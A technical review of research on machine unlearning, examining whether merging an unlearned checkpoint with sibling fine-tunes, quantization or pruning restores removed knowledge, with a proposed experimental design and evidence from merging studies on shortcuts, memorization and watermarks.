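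Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, carried out the test on language models. They interpolated between the original model and the unlearned checkpoint and measured forgetting on MUSE. The models stayed functionally close to the original for much of the path, and strong forgetting appeared only near particular regions. Forgetting therefore had a threshold, far enough along the path that a partial update did little. This suggests that a half-strength update often achieves much less than half the forgetting of a full one. However, "much of the path" is too loose a description to establish that the model at the halfway point always still recalls the removed knowledge.

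Cheng and Amiri also found that as the model moved away from the original, its ability to continue a passage word for word faded before its ability to answer questions about the content. They describe this as suppressing first and unlearning later. The calculation above suggests one reason: reciting a passage fails as soon as the model favors one wrong word, while answering a question may require only one fact. Merging moves the model back toward the original, so as the unlearning coefficient shrinks, the facts should return before the exact wording does. A publisher who tested a merged model only for verbatim copying could miss knowledge that had already come back.

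Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, did a similar experiment with image classifiers. They drew a straight line from the original classifier to each of three unlearned ones and found no intermediate point that unlearned better than the unlearned endpoint. This gives only limited support to the view that anything less than the full update is worse, because two of the three endpoints had barely forgotten anything. A classifier trained without the forget set got 10.5% of it wrong, while the two unlearned by fine-tuning and by gradient ascent got 0.4% and 0.06% wrong. Moving back from those endpoints could hardly show forgetting being lost. The third, unlearned by training on random labels, got 4.1% wrong. Only its line provides much information, and even that endpoint had less than half of the desired forgetting.

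Shi and Wang's results with another method bear more directly on partial updates. The method subtracts a multiple of a task vector learned from the forget set, so choosing the multiple means choosing a point on a straight line. They tuned the multiple extensively to make an image classifier forget a whole class, but kept getting either too little forgetting or too much damage to the rest of the model. On one dataset, the classifier still recognized about three quarters of the class at the setting they chose. Evidently, some unlearning directions have no setting between zero and full strength that works well.

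### What a barrier on the path means

Two groups have also checked the linear path for a barrier, a stretch in the middle where the model does worse than at the ends. Siddiqui and colleagues found a high barrier between the original classifier and one trained from scratch without the forget set, although both started from the same random weights. Unlearning methods that somewhat resisted relearning also produced a barrier, but SCRUB, whose forgotten pictures came back easily, did not. They interpret the lack of a barrier as a sign that the unlearned model has not moved far enough from the original, so the old knowledge is still easy to recover.

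The barrier was almost uninformative when Chen and colleagues applied the idea to language models and TOFU. It was zero for all 42 checkpoints made with gradient difference, NPO, RMU or FRP, and only the four made with selective pruning had a barrier. These 42 include FRP models that resisted relearning well and RMU models that did not, so a barrier can't explain that difference.

A zero loss barrier means that a builder who merges an unlearned checkpoint with its original model gets no obvious warning that the forgetting has weakened. It also doesn't show whether the knowledge returns gradually or suddenly, since either can happen without a bump in the loss.

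### Rounding and pruning

The best-known demonstration that small updates are easy to lose involves no training. People often quantize a model, rounding its weights to a few levels so that it fits on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024; not the group that devised NPO) quantized unlearned models on MUSE. With unlearning methods that include a term to protect general ability, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits per weight. Counting the original model as 100%, rounding brought back 78% of the knowledge that unlearning had removed. In the example they highlight, a gradient-ascent model went from 13% to about 89% on the Harry Potter books.

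One explanation for why rounding an unlearned model's weights can bring the knowledge back is that the unlearning updates are small. Developers unlearn with very small learning rates, around 0.00001 or less on the common benchmarks, because larger ones damage the model. Rounding to N bits replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of a step, which is the largest absolute weight in the block divided by 2^(N−1). With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.4, the step is 0.05. An unlearning change of 0.00004 then moves about one weight in 1,250 across a rounding boundary. The rest round to the same values as before unlearning, so the rounded checkpoint is nearly identical to the rounded original.

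This differs from using an unlearning coefficient close to zero, because the few weights that do cross a boundary move by a whole step, 1,250 times the original change. If weights lie at random positions between the levels, rounding preserves the average change, as DARE does, but concentrates it in one weight in 1,250. DARE with a drop rate above 99.9% would have a similar effect. The 2024 result therefore shows that unlearning can fail when a tiny fraction of the weights carries the whole update and rounding adds noise to every weight. It doesn't show how much of the knowledge returns when the update is merged at half strength.

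Rounding does not always bring back forgotten knowledge, either. When Siddiqui and colleagues rounded their image classifiers to fewer and fewer bits, accuracy on the forgotten pictures stayed at the unlearned level until the classifiers collapsed at close to 8 bits. They suggest that language models are vulnerable to rounding because they have many more weights, so unlearning can succeed with a smaller change to each. Fine-tuning the same kind of classifier restored accuracy on the forgotten pictures almost completely, so forgetting that survives rounding can still be fragile in other ways.

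Pruning, which shrinks a model by setting many of its weights to zero, could also remove part of an unlearning update. Fan and colleagues list it with light fine-tuning and quantization among the ways others have restored forgotten content. Pruning an unlearned model's smallest weights erases the unlearning changes to those weights and leaves the changes to the remaining weights at full strength. The trimming step of TIES is similar, but it removes the smallest changes rather than the smallest weights.

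### Distance or the choice of weights

Siddiqui and colleagues concluded from their classifiers that larger unlearning updates should be harder to undo. Methods that left the model far from the original resisted relearning better, and distance predicted resistance more reliably than the presence of a barrier did. To test the idea, they built two methods that increase distance. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training on the retain set. The other adds a term to the training loss that rewards distance from the original. Both resisted relearning far better than existing methods. A third method, designed to create a barrier, did create one, but it moved the weights less and resisted relearning less. The classifiers that resisted relearning best also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

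Chen and colleagues dispute that distance from the original weights is what matters. They added random noise to the feed-forward weights of the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without any unlearning, until the model had moved a distance of 404, about 15 times as far as RMU had moved it. The cybersecurity score fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, whereas RMU's much smaller change had lowered it to 47.9%. A predictor based on distance would rate the noisy model as extremely resistant to relearning, even though it had forgotten almost nothing. Distance alone is therefore not evidence of successful unlearning, but this experiment is not a fair test of Siddiqui and colleagues' noise method, which trains the model on the retain set after adding the noise.

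As an alternative, Chen and colleagues propose a score for where the update falls. They multiply each weight's absolute size by the ratio of its input's activity on forget-set text to that on retain-set text, which gives a map of the weights that matter mainly for the forget set. Inverting the ratio gives a map for the retain set. They then measure how closely the pattern of squared weight changes matches each map, and subtract the retain-set match from the forget-set match. The score is high when the update is concentrated on weights that serve the forget set and avoids those that serve the retain set.

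They ranked 30 TOFU checkpoints by this score and by distance from the original model, and compared each ranking with how much the models recovered after fine-tuning on both the forget and retain sets. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery. The correlation was −0.78 for their score and −0.36 for distance. Because they had designed FRP on the same principle as the score, they repeated the comparison without the FRP checkpoints, and the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. On the larger of the two models, the correlation for distance then became slightly positive, so checkpoints further from the original tended to recover a little more.

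A comparison at equal distance supports the same conclusion. Selective pruning and FRP each had an update of about 120, but fine-tuning on both sets raised extraction strength by 0.144 for selective pruning and 0.049 for FRP. The FRP model had also lost more general ability (utility of 0.366 against 0.499), so part of its resistance may be due to damage. Chen and colleagues address this by comparing FRP and RMU at matched utility, and FRP recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times less than RMU in every band where both had a checkpoint.

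Their score separates pruning from gradient difference, NPO and RMU, but it is of little help in judging which of those three is more robust. All three spread small changes over many weights and score close to zero. Most of the unlearned checkpoints that a builder could download probably come from methods like these. The distance the weights moved doesn't rank the three by robustness either. In the table, NPO moved the weights further than gradient difference, and RMU moved them further than both, but recovery after fine-tuning on the retain set was nearly the same for gradient difference and NPO, and larger for RMU.

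So for language models, the evidence favors the choice of weights over distance. The disagreement with Siddiqui and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because their distant classifiers had been retrained until they worked again. There, a large distance probably means training has rebuilt much of the model, while in Chen and colleagues' experiments it can also come from random noise or broken knowledge.

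### Why a merge is a different disturbance

Both explanations are about fine-tuning and would need changes to apply to merging. Fine-tuning follows a gradient, which for a weight in a linear layer is proportional to the activity of its input. Chen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on the retain set therefore barely changes weights that are active only on forgotten content, so edits to those weights survive. A linear merge shrinks those edits as much as any others, regardless of activity.

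Merging also removes the protection that a long unlearning update gives against fine-tuning, which can move the weights only a limited distance in a limited number of steps. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the forget set, they used about 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. Their optimizer changes a weight by about the learning rate in each step, so no weight can have moved by much more than 0.0005. FRP zeroes at most 30 million of the model's billion weights and still moves the model by 111, so the zeroed weights had a typical size of at least 0.02. Restoring them would mean moving them at least 40 times as far as the fine-tuning could. An even linear merge undoes half of the update in one operation, however long the update is. Each weight that FRP had set to zero comes back at half its original size, plus half of whatever change the sibling made to it.

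With TIES, however, the choice of weights could matter. A sibling whose training data rarely activates the forget-critical inputs will hardly change the weights attached to them. The unlearning changes there would be large enough to survive trimming, and little would oppose them when TIES chooses a sign. If TIES averages only over the models with a surviving entry and λ = 1, the weights would stay at zero and the forgetting might survive. A thinly spread update, such as NPO's or RMU's, has no such advantage unless the sibling happened to leave the same weights alone.

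Rounding the weights adds errors that are unrelated to what the model has learned or forgotten, whereas merging with a sibling model moves the weights toward ones that still encode the knowledge.

An unlearning method that resists one kind of fine-tuning may not resist another. Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP and found that methods that push the output probabilities away from the original model's, such as NPO, generally held up better after fine-tuning on some of the forgotten material, while methods that disrupt the hidden representations, such as RMU, held up better after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Since the ranking reversed between the two kinds of fine-tuning, the ranking under merging could differ from both.

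## Have merges that include an unlearned model been tested?

As of October 2026, no paper found on arXiv, where most machine-learning researchers post their work, merges an unlearned language model with an ordinary fine-tune of the same base model and then tests whether the removed knowledge returns. Someone may have described such a test on a forum or a model's download page.

Researchers have mostly studied merging as a way to unlearn. The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) covers methods that subtract a task vector learned from the forget set. *Unmerge* (2026) applies task arithmetic to a three-billion-parameter language model and reaches a forget quality of 0.13 at a utility of 0.630, compared with 0.09 and 0.633 for RMU. This work uses merging to produce the unlearned model but does not then merge that model with a fine-tune that still has the knowledge.

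The nearest experiments either mix an unlearned model with its own original or merge several unlearned models with each other.

### Mixing an unlearned CLIP model with its original

CLIP matches pictures with text and classifies a picture by choosing the label whose representation is closest to the picture's. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, tried to make it forget a narrow group of pictures, such as one kind of monkey, while keeping the rest. They first fine-tuned selected layers until CLIP stopped matching the unwanted pictures with their label, then fine-tuned it on similar pictures that it should still recognize. Both steps damaged CLIP's general ability, so they averaged the resulting weights with those of the original model to repair it.

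That last step is a linear merge with θ0 in place of the sibling. It measures only dilution, because no sibling adds its own changes.

In one experiment, the unwanted pictures were the airplanes in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues varied the mixing proportion α and measured accuracy on the airplanes, on the other nine classes and on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Their formula attaches α to the unlearned model. In the results, however, airplane accuracy climbs toward the original's as α grows, so α must be the original's share there. On that reading, the unlearning coefficient is 1 − α:

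| Unlearning coefficient | Airplanes (to forget) | Other CIFAR-10 classes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0% | 22.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 27.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 42.7% | 22.4% |
| 0.35 | 8.8% | 63.2% | 41.2% |
| 0.3 | 12.8% | 66.7% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 68.8% | 78.7% | 60.5% |
| 0 (original) | 69.2% | 64.4% | 62.3% |

An even merge restored almost none of the model's accuracy on airplanes. With 30% of the unlearning update left, the model still got 87% of the airplanes wrong, but with 10% left the forgetting was gone. Most of the accuracy therefore returned between 30% and 10%, and the sweep tested no values in between.

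Some of the forgetting in the upper rows is general damage. A model that keeps 90% of the update identifies 1% of ImageNet pictures, so hardly anyone would merge it. With half the update, it has recovered only about a third of its ImageNet accuracy. The row at 0.35 is better evidence, because accuracy on the other nine classes is 63.2%, close to the original's 64.4%, while accuracy on airplanes is 8.8%. Forgetting can therefore remain after about two thirds of an update is removed, at least for one class in one image model.

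A typical unlearned language model would probably do worse than this CLIP model. In the simplified calculation for a single answer, the deeper the unlearning, the further the update can shrink before the answer returns, and this CLIP update was so deep that it wrecked the model. Developers usually stop unlearning language models much earlier to protect general ability, and Cheng and Amiri's results on MUSE suggest that a partial update achieves little.

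The sweep also shows how someone merging models could undo forgetting by accident. Accuracy on the other classes and on ImageNet was highest at a coefficient of 0.1, so someone who tuned the merge weight only on general benchmarks would have chosen the one setting that restored the forgotten airplane class.

### Merges in which every parent was unlearned

In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) from Zhejiang University merged two unlearned models for a competition to remove sensitive content from OLMo-7B. They trained both with NPO plus terms that protect the retain set, but with different settings. Each model used a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a layer's weights. One model forgot too much and the other too little, and the team merged the two adapters with TIES.

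They checked the balance with a membership-inference test, which uses a model's prediction errors to infer whether it was trained on a given text. The test's AUC is the probability that a random forget-set text scores as more familiar than a random text the model never saw. At 0.5, the test can't distinguish the two. A value near 1 means the model still predicts forget-set texts better than unseen ones, and a value near 0 means it predicts them suspiciously badly. The AUC was 0.022 for the model that forgot too much, 0.818 for the other model and 0.501 for the merge.

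On this test, the merge moved 60% of the way from the more thoroughly unlearned parent to the less thoroughly unlearned one. On the competition's task score, which combines reciting and answering on the forget and retain sets, it moved only 9% of the way. The parents scored 0.968 and 0.659, and the merge scored 0.939. How much the merge appears to dilute the unlearning therefore depends on the test.

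The choice of merging rule mattered a great deal. The overall score averages the task score, a membership score that peaks at an AUC of 0.5, and MMLU accuracy. The two parents scored 0.481 and 0.504, and the merges scored as follows:

| Merging rule | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.244 |
| DARE, then linear | 0.440 |
| Keeping only the largest changes | 0.558 |
| DARE, then TIES | 0.561 |
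| TIES | 0.806 |

The linear merge scored 0.244, lower than either parent. A model that had forgotten nothing would score close to zero on the first two components and get about 0.16 from MMLU, so 0.244 is roughly the score to expect if merging had undone most of the unlearning. A merge that had broken the model would also score low, and the combined score can't distinguish the two cases.

Xu and colleagues tried keeping 60%, 80% or all of the entries of each update when merging with TIES, and 80% worked best. Keeping all of them left the forget set looking more familiar, which they attribute to the model that had forgotten too little. Keeping 60% caused too much forgetting, perhaps because trimming removed small changes that protected the retain set. If so, trimming an unlearning update can also strengthen forgetting.

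Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, merged many more updates. They taught invented medical reports and labor contracts to models that handle both pictures and text, then made deletion requests one at a time, each covering seven people. For each request, they used gradient difference to train a separate adapter from the same starting model, and then merged all the adapters. The starting Qwen2-VL-7B correctly answered 89.0% of the picture questions about the most recent targets. After 50 requests, merging with task arithmetic reduced this to 42.8%, TIES to 39.5%, DARE to 36.7% and their own method to 31.4%.

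They also ran a leave-one-out test on the first 20 requests. For each request, they merged the other 19 adapters and asked about the seven people whose adapter was left out. Accuracy averaged only 5.64 points higher than with the left-out adapter alone, and for one request it was lower, even though the unlearning coefficient for those people was zero. The share of the lost knowledge this represents depends on how far each adapter had lowered accuracy in the first place, but some of the forgetting clearly came from adapters trained to forget other people.

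The same thing seems to happen in the CLIP experiments. Zhang and colleagues made three models that had forgotten ships, airplanes and cats respectively. The airplane model still recognized 60.5% of ships, and the ship model still recognized 78.5% of airplanes, so each retained what the other had lost. Merging these two models produced one that recognized 10.0% of ships and 10.0% of airplanes, compared with 68.1% and 81.5% for the original. Adding the cat model to the merge lowered these figures to 5.1% and 5.7%. If these were even averages, adding the cat model reduced the other two updates from a half to a third of their strength, yet the forgetting deepened, which dilution alone cannot explain. The cat model itself recognized only 51.5% of ships.

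Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, offer an explanation from image generators. They separately unlearned artistic styles and objects from Stable Diffusion and merged the resulting models with TIES, which preserved the remaining abilities better overall than the other generic add-ons they tried. Their unlearning method teaches the model to draw a harmless substitute in place of the unwanted concept. Updates for different concepts were highly correlated when they shared a substitute. Averaging such models leaves the changes they have in common at full strength, as it does for descendants of one unlearned checkpoint.

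An ordinary fine-tune has no unlearning update, so it cannot reinforce the forgetting in this way. Merges among unlearned models can therefore overstate how well forgetting would survive a merge with ordinary fine-tunes. The ZJUKLAB merge differs even more from the case in question, because both of its parents had unlearned the same texts and neither had the knowledge intact.

Lee and colleagues also mixed unlearned image generators with the original model. For many concepts, the pictures looked the same over a wide range of proportions as the unlearned model's share increased, and then the concept abruptly disappeared. They warn that anyone merging such models must choose proportions that keep every unlearned concept past the point where it disappears.

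### The missing experiment

A direct test needs an original model θ0, an unlearned checkpoint θu and a sibling θs that started from θ0. For the linear rule, with w as the merge weight of the unlearned checkpoint, the test and its controls are:

| Merge | Purpose |
|---|---|
| w·θu + (1 − w)·θs | The merge under test |
| w·θ0 + (1 − w)·θs | The same merge without unlearning |
| w·θu + (1 − w)·θ0 | Dilution without a sibling's changes |
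| w·θn + (1 − w)·θs | The same merge with θn, a model never trained on the forget set |

The first merge differs from the second by exactly w·τu, so any gap in their scores is due to the surviving part of the unlearning update. The first differs from the third by (1 − w)·τs, so the gap between their scores measures what the sibling's own training adds or removes. The fourth merge shows the most that unlearning could achieve. If it recalls the forget set as well as the first does, the knowledge comes from the sibling, and even perfect unlearning of the other parent would not have kept it out.

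Experimenters can get a θn only for material they taught the model themselves, such as TOFU's invented authors. They would fine-tune Llama on all 200 authors to get θ0, and on only the authors to be kept to get θn. They would also have to train the siblings from θ0, since an ordinary Llama fine-tune was never trained on these authors. A second run on WMDP would cover knowledge from pretraining. For that run, they could download siblings but would have no θn.

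The test should include at least three unlearning methods, such as gradient difference, NPO and RMU, because their updates differ in kind. It should also include several sibling fine-tunes, say one for mathematics, one for another language, one for general instructions and one for the subject of the forget set. The mathematics sibling is the unrelated-domain control. If merging with it restores as much knowledge as merging with the subject sibling, the cause is probably dilution.

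Merge weights should run from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth, with finer steps wherever the score jumps. In the CLIP sweep, nearly the whole return fell into one gap between settings. Task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP need sweeps too, with θ0 as the reference model for the first three. An experimenter who unlearns with LoRA should add the adapters to the full weights before merging. Averaging the two small matrices of each adapter separately gives

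(B1 + B2)/2 · (A1 + A2)/2 = ¼(B1A1 + B2A2 + B1A2 + B2A1)

This leaves each update at a quarter of its strength instead of a half and adds two products that belong to neither model.

Three unlearning methods, four siblings, five merging rules and eleven merge weights make 660 merged models. Merging takes little compute. Wang and colleagues combined 20 adapters and saved a complete model in about 49 seconds without a graphics processor. Testing would take most of the time, particularly because DARE needs several random draws and each unlearning method needs several training runs. The repeated training runs are needed because two checkpoints from one method can differ a good deal.

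### What could distort the result

Multiple-choice scores can overstate how much knowledge a merge brings back. A model with general knowledge can beat guessing on a subject it doesn't know by ruling out implausible options. RMU disrupts the representations of a whole topic, so it may remove this ability too. A merge that reduces the disruption could raise the score from 27% to 35% without making any specialist knowledge available. Scores can also understate what a model knows. Fan and colleagues' RMU model scored near chance but could still write out some correct answers. The experiment therefore needs written answers as well as multiple-choice questions.

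General damage to the unlearned model can also make merge results hard to interpret. The merged ZJUKLAB model scored 0.480 on MMLU, close to the better parent's 0.491, which would suggest it was undamaged. But when Xu and colleagues asked it 50 common-knowledge questions, it scored 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original model. Asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, it repeated the digit 6. Merging a model this damaged with an undamaged fine-tune of the same base model would bring back answers on every subject, and an experimenter who tested only the forget set would mistake this for recovery of the removed knowledge. Questions on nearby subjects that nobody tried to remove would expose the mistake.

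A sibling trained on the forgotten subject raises the merge's score for a different reason, and a sibling whose training weakened its knowledge of the subject lowers it. Replacing the original model's score in the recovered fraction with the score of the same merge made without unlearning corrects for both effects. If the original scores 60%, the unlearned checkpoint 30% and the merge 50%, the uncorrected fraction is two thirds. If the same merge without unlearning scores only 54%, the merge has regained 20 of a possible 24 points, or 83%.

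A sibling trained on general instructions might carry changes that revive the removed knowledge, in addition to diluting the unlearning update. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a model that had unlearned MUSE's news articles and had become worse at answering questions in general. Fine-tuning it on a large set of ordinary instructions restored its MMLU accuracy and also its knowledge of the articles, although that data was unlikely to contain them. Merging θu with θ0 separates the effect of dilution from the effect of the sibling's own changes.

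Tuning the merge on the test data would make the result look better than it is. The ZJUKLAB merge had a nearly perfect membership score of 0.997 on the data the organizers supplied for local experiments, but only 0.048 on additional data they had withheld. Xu and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets caused the drop. They also found that the public OLMo reference model had an AUC of 0.46, not the ideal 0.5. Experimenters should choose merge weights on one part of the forget set, report results on another, and measure the AUC of θn instead of assuming it is 0.5.

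### Unlearning before or after the merge

A builder can merge an unlearned checkpoint with another fine-tune of the same base model, or merge the original with that fine-tune and unlearn afterwards. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to compare the two orders, but does not test merging. It applies pairs of methods for editing facts, compressing models and unlearning to the same model in both orders, covering 417 combinations.

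They define two measures from a success score between 0 and 1. Order-free error is 1 minus the success of the better order, and order sensitivity is the absolute difference in success between the two orders. The printed formula for order-free error uses the worse order, but the text describes the better one, and only the text's definition fits the published results. For example, gradient difference combined with LoRA fact editing has an error of 0.30 and a sensitivity of 0.24 on WMDP. Accuracy in the order not used for the error would be 54% under the text's definition, but 6% under the printed formula, which is far below guessing.

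In that example, the model answered about 30% or about 54% of the hazardous questions correctly, depending on the order. For RMU with the same editing method, the error was 0.29 and the sensitivity 0.00. A general benchmark would not have shown such differences. With the pruning method Wanda and the fact-editing method MEMIT, order did not affect MMLU accuracy but changed the success of the edits by 0.24.

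For merging, success would be the share of forget-set questions that the final model gets wrong. If the model answers 50% correctly when unlearning comes first and 30% when merging comes first, the order-free error is 0.30 and the order sensitivity is 0.20. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also compute both measures over a range of settings, as areas above or between curves, and the merge weight is the natural setting to vary here. Merging first takes much more compute to test, because each merged model needs its own unlearning run. Experimenters could avoid most of that compute by first merging θu at a range of weights, then testing the reverse order only at a few weights on either side of the one where the knowledge returns.

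## What happens in a merge to something only one parent has learned?

Researchers have often taught one model something its siblings never learned, merged the models, and tested whether the result still had it. These experiments are evidence about what a merge would do to an unlearning update, which is also a change that only one parent has.

### Shared skills last and private ones fade

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) reported early on, in *Fuse to Forget*, that merging tends to preserve what the parents share and lose what only one of them has. They fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted a shortcut in each copy's training data. One shortcut was a made-up token that appeared only in reviews labelled negative. Each copy learned its shortcut almost perfectly.

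Linear interpolation between two copies with different shortcuts removed both shortcuts around the middle of the path, while accuracy on ordinary reviews held steady. When the two copies shared one shortcut and each also had one of its own, the shared shortcut survived with a small loss. Averaging six copies, each with its own shortcut, left accuracy on the shortcut examples near chance and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary reviews. A single model trained on all the data kept most of the shortcuts.

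Zaman and colleagues then tested memorized text, which is closer to what unlearning targets. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each, 1,000 of them shared by all copies. Their score compares a model's prediction error on an article with GPT-2's error before fine-tuning, and is 1 if the two are equal and approaches 0 as the model memorizes the article. Each copy scored about 0.22 on its own articles. Merges of two, three and four copies scored 0.49, 0.66 and 0.76 on articles that only one parent was trained on, and between 0.23 and 0.24 on the shared ones.

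The logarithm of this score roughly measures the reduction in prediction error. On that scale, the merges kept 47% of the private memorization at a merge weight of 50%, 28% at 33%, and 18% at 25%. The private change shrank nearly in proportion to its merge weight, or slightly faster. Prediction error changes smoothly even when a right-or-wrong test would show a sudden jump.

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, found the same pattern in a small image classifier at every merge weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They first trained it to 61% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They then trained one copy further on pictures where the color of a square in the corner revealed the class, and another on pictures where the pattern of a noise patch in the opposite corner revealed it.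 The table shows the accuracy of merges that include the color-trained copy.

| Merge weight of the color-trained copy | Pictures with colored squares, other parent trained on noise | Pictures with colored squares, other parent also trained on colors | Plain pictures, other parent trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98.6% | 98.5% | 60.9% |
| 0.9 | 96.3% | 98.3% | 61.0% |
| 0.8 | 90.3% | 97.7% | 60.9% |
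| 0.7 | 79.0% | 97.2% | 60.9% |
| 0.6 | 69.6% | 96.9% | 60.9% |
| 0.5 | 65.0% | 96.7% | 60.9% |
| 0 | 59.4% | 98.5% | 60.8% |

Learning the colored squares raised one copy's accuracy by about 39 points. An even merge with the noise-trained copy kept 14% of that gain, and a merge with a weight of 0.8 on the color-trained copy kept 79%. With a weight of 0.7 on the noise-trained copy, the merge kept only about 14% of the gain from learning the noise patterns, compared with half for the colors at the same weight. Skills that only one parent has learned can therefore disappear at different merge weights, even when they were equally strong before the merge.

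Hess and colleagues also trained a noise model starting from the color model, instead of starting both models from the same weights. The later training overwrote most of the color skill, and accuracy on colored squares fell to 65%. An even merge of the two models still scored 80%, compared with 65% when they had been trained separately. By analogy, merging an unlearned model with one of its own fine-tunes should preserve more of the unlearning than merging it with a separate fine-tune of the original model, even if fine-tuning the unlearned model had revived some of the knowledge.

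### Which parent holds the private change?

Zaman and colleagues count knowledge as shared when two parents score alike on a test of it, and as unshared when their scores differ. By this definition, an unlearned checkpoint and an ordinary sibling don't share the forgotten knowledge, because only the sibling answers questions about it. One could then conclude that the merged model should lose that knowledge.

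In all of these experiments, one parent's training had added the private skill by changing weights that the parents shared, and averaging moved the merged model back toward those shared weights. In the unlearning case, the private change is the unlearning update, and the forgotten knowledge was already in θ0, so averaging tends to preserve it. The experiments therefore suggest that merging brings the knowledge back.

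The conclusion reverses if θ0 never held the subject and the sibling learned it in its own fine-tuning. Merging then weakens the knowledge, because only the sibling's fine-tuning added it. An experimenter who fine-tuned TOFU's invented authors into the sibling instead of the original model would be testing this case, and would probably see more forgetting than a real merge would produce.

Merging can also weaken a behavior that both parents share if different weights produce it in each. Zaman and colleagues trained one BERT copy to use a made-up token only when a second token accompanied it, and another to use the first token wherever it appeared. Both copies got the examples of the narrower rule right, because the broader rule covers them too. But accuracy on these shortcut examples dropped at some points on the path between the copies. Zaman and colleagues interpret this as one rule replacing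 the other, with the two almost never combining.

This could happen to forgetting as well. Two checkpoints might forget the same text by different means, one through NPO and the other through RMU, and a merge of them could recall text that neither parent recalls. The ZJUKLAB team's plain average of two unlearned models scored lower than either parent, which may be an example, although general damage would also explain the lower score.

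### When people want the private change to fade

Much of the practical interest in merging comes from this effect. Crisostomi describes a common but little-studied practice of merging a fine-tuned model with its own base to recover skills that fine-tuning weakened. In one of his examples, a language model fine-tuned for bioacoustics, the study of animal sounds, regained its ability to follow instructions and still did well on its specialty. Merging an unlearned checkpoint with its base shrinks the unlearning update, so the removed knowledge would come back along with other lost skills.

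Zaman and colleagues used merging to reduce bias. They trained one tweet classifier on data that tied the label to the author's age, and another on data that tied it to the author's gender. When they merged the two at their chosen weights, the gap between predictions for younger and older authors fell from 0.185 to 0.063, while accuracy stayed at about 87%.

*MergeBench* by He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tests merging on larger language models, using Llama and Gemma models with two to nine billion weights. He and colleagues fine-tuned five specialists from each base model, one each for mathematics, coding, other languages, instruction following and safety. They then merged the five specialists with eight methods and tested the results on general knowledge, reading comprehension and translation, which the base models already did well. The merged models kept more of these abilities than models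 trained on all five subjects at once. Smaller coefficients on the task vectors preserved more, as did methods such as TIES that keep only the largest changes. DARE, which drops changes at random, preserved less.

These merges combined specialists with each other and never with the base model, so the recovery came only from diluting each specialist's changes. The settings that best protect a base model's abilities keep the merged weights close to θ0, which still contains the removed knowledge. DARE's weaker result may only reflect added noise that harms every ability. It doesn't imply that DARE would keep the knowledge removed, since random dropping leaves the expected unlearning coefficient unchanged.

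In MergeBench, merging models with eight or nine billion weights recovered over 90% of the specialists' scores, although only one parent in five had trained on each subject. This seems to contradict the rule about private skills. Part of the explanation is that the base models could already do some mathematics and coding, so a merged model can reach a high share of the specialist's score while losing much of what the specialist had gained. He and colleagues also tuned most of the merging methods on validation tasks for the specialists' subjects, so they chose coefficients that kept those skills. A builder who merges an unlearned checkpoint will rarely have a test of forgetting among the validation tasks, so the tuning usually won't favor keeping the unlearning update.

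### Watermarks and fingerprints

Some model owners put a mark in their weights to recognize their model in someone else's product. Several teams have merged marked models with unmarked ones, so the mark is a small change that only one parent has.

In an early test, Cong, He and colleagues (2024), in *Have You Merged My Model?*, marked the chat version of Llama-2-7B in two ways and merged it with WizardMath-7B, a mathematics fine-tune of the same pretrained model. The first mark was a watermark that makes the model, at full precision, answer nearly every question with a sentence announcing the watermark. The model behaves normally when its weights are rounded to 8 bits, because the training keeps each weight within the range that rounds to its old value. The second was a fingerprint, which the owner adds by fine-tuning the model to answer a few secret prompts with a fixed phrase.

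The table gives the share of tests in which the merged model still showed the mark. Cong and colleagues used 200 test questions for the watermark but only eight prompts for the fingerprint, so each fingerprint result is a multiple of 12.5%.

| Merge weight of the marked model | Watermark, task arithmetic | Watermark, TIES | Fingerprint, task arithmetic | Fingerprint, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 43.5% | 17.5% | 100% | 100% |
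| 0.7 | 2.5% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 7% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 6% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

Because the merge weights add up to 1, task arithmetic here is the same as linear merging. With this method, the watermark needed most of its original strength to show up, while the fingerprint needed about half. Both went from nearly absent to mostly present over a range of a few tenths in merge weight.

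TIES preserved the fingerprint even at a merge weight of 0.2, probably because the sibling had few competing changes at the parameters the fingerprint depended on. The watermark, however, never appeared in more than 22.5% of tests, even at a merge weight of 0.9. The reference model was the pretrained Llama-2-7B, so the size of the chat training's changes probably determined which of the watermark's changes TIES kept.

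When Cong and colleagues applied DARE before TIES and merged the models in equal proportions, the watermark returned in 98.5% of tests. DARE enlarges the changes it keeps, and here it enlarged the watermark so much that the merged model produced it even after the weights were rounded to 8 bits, and the model became useless.

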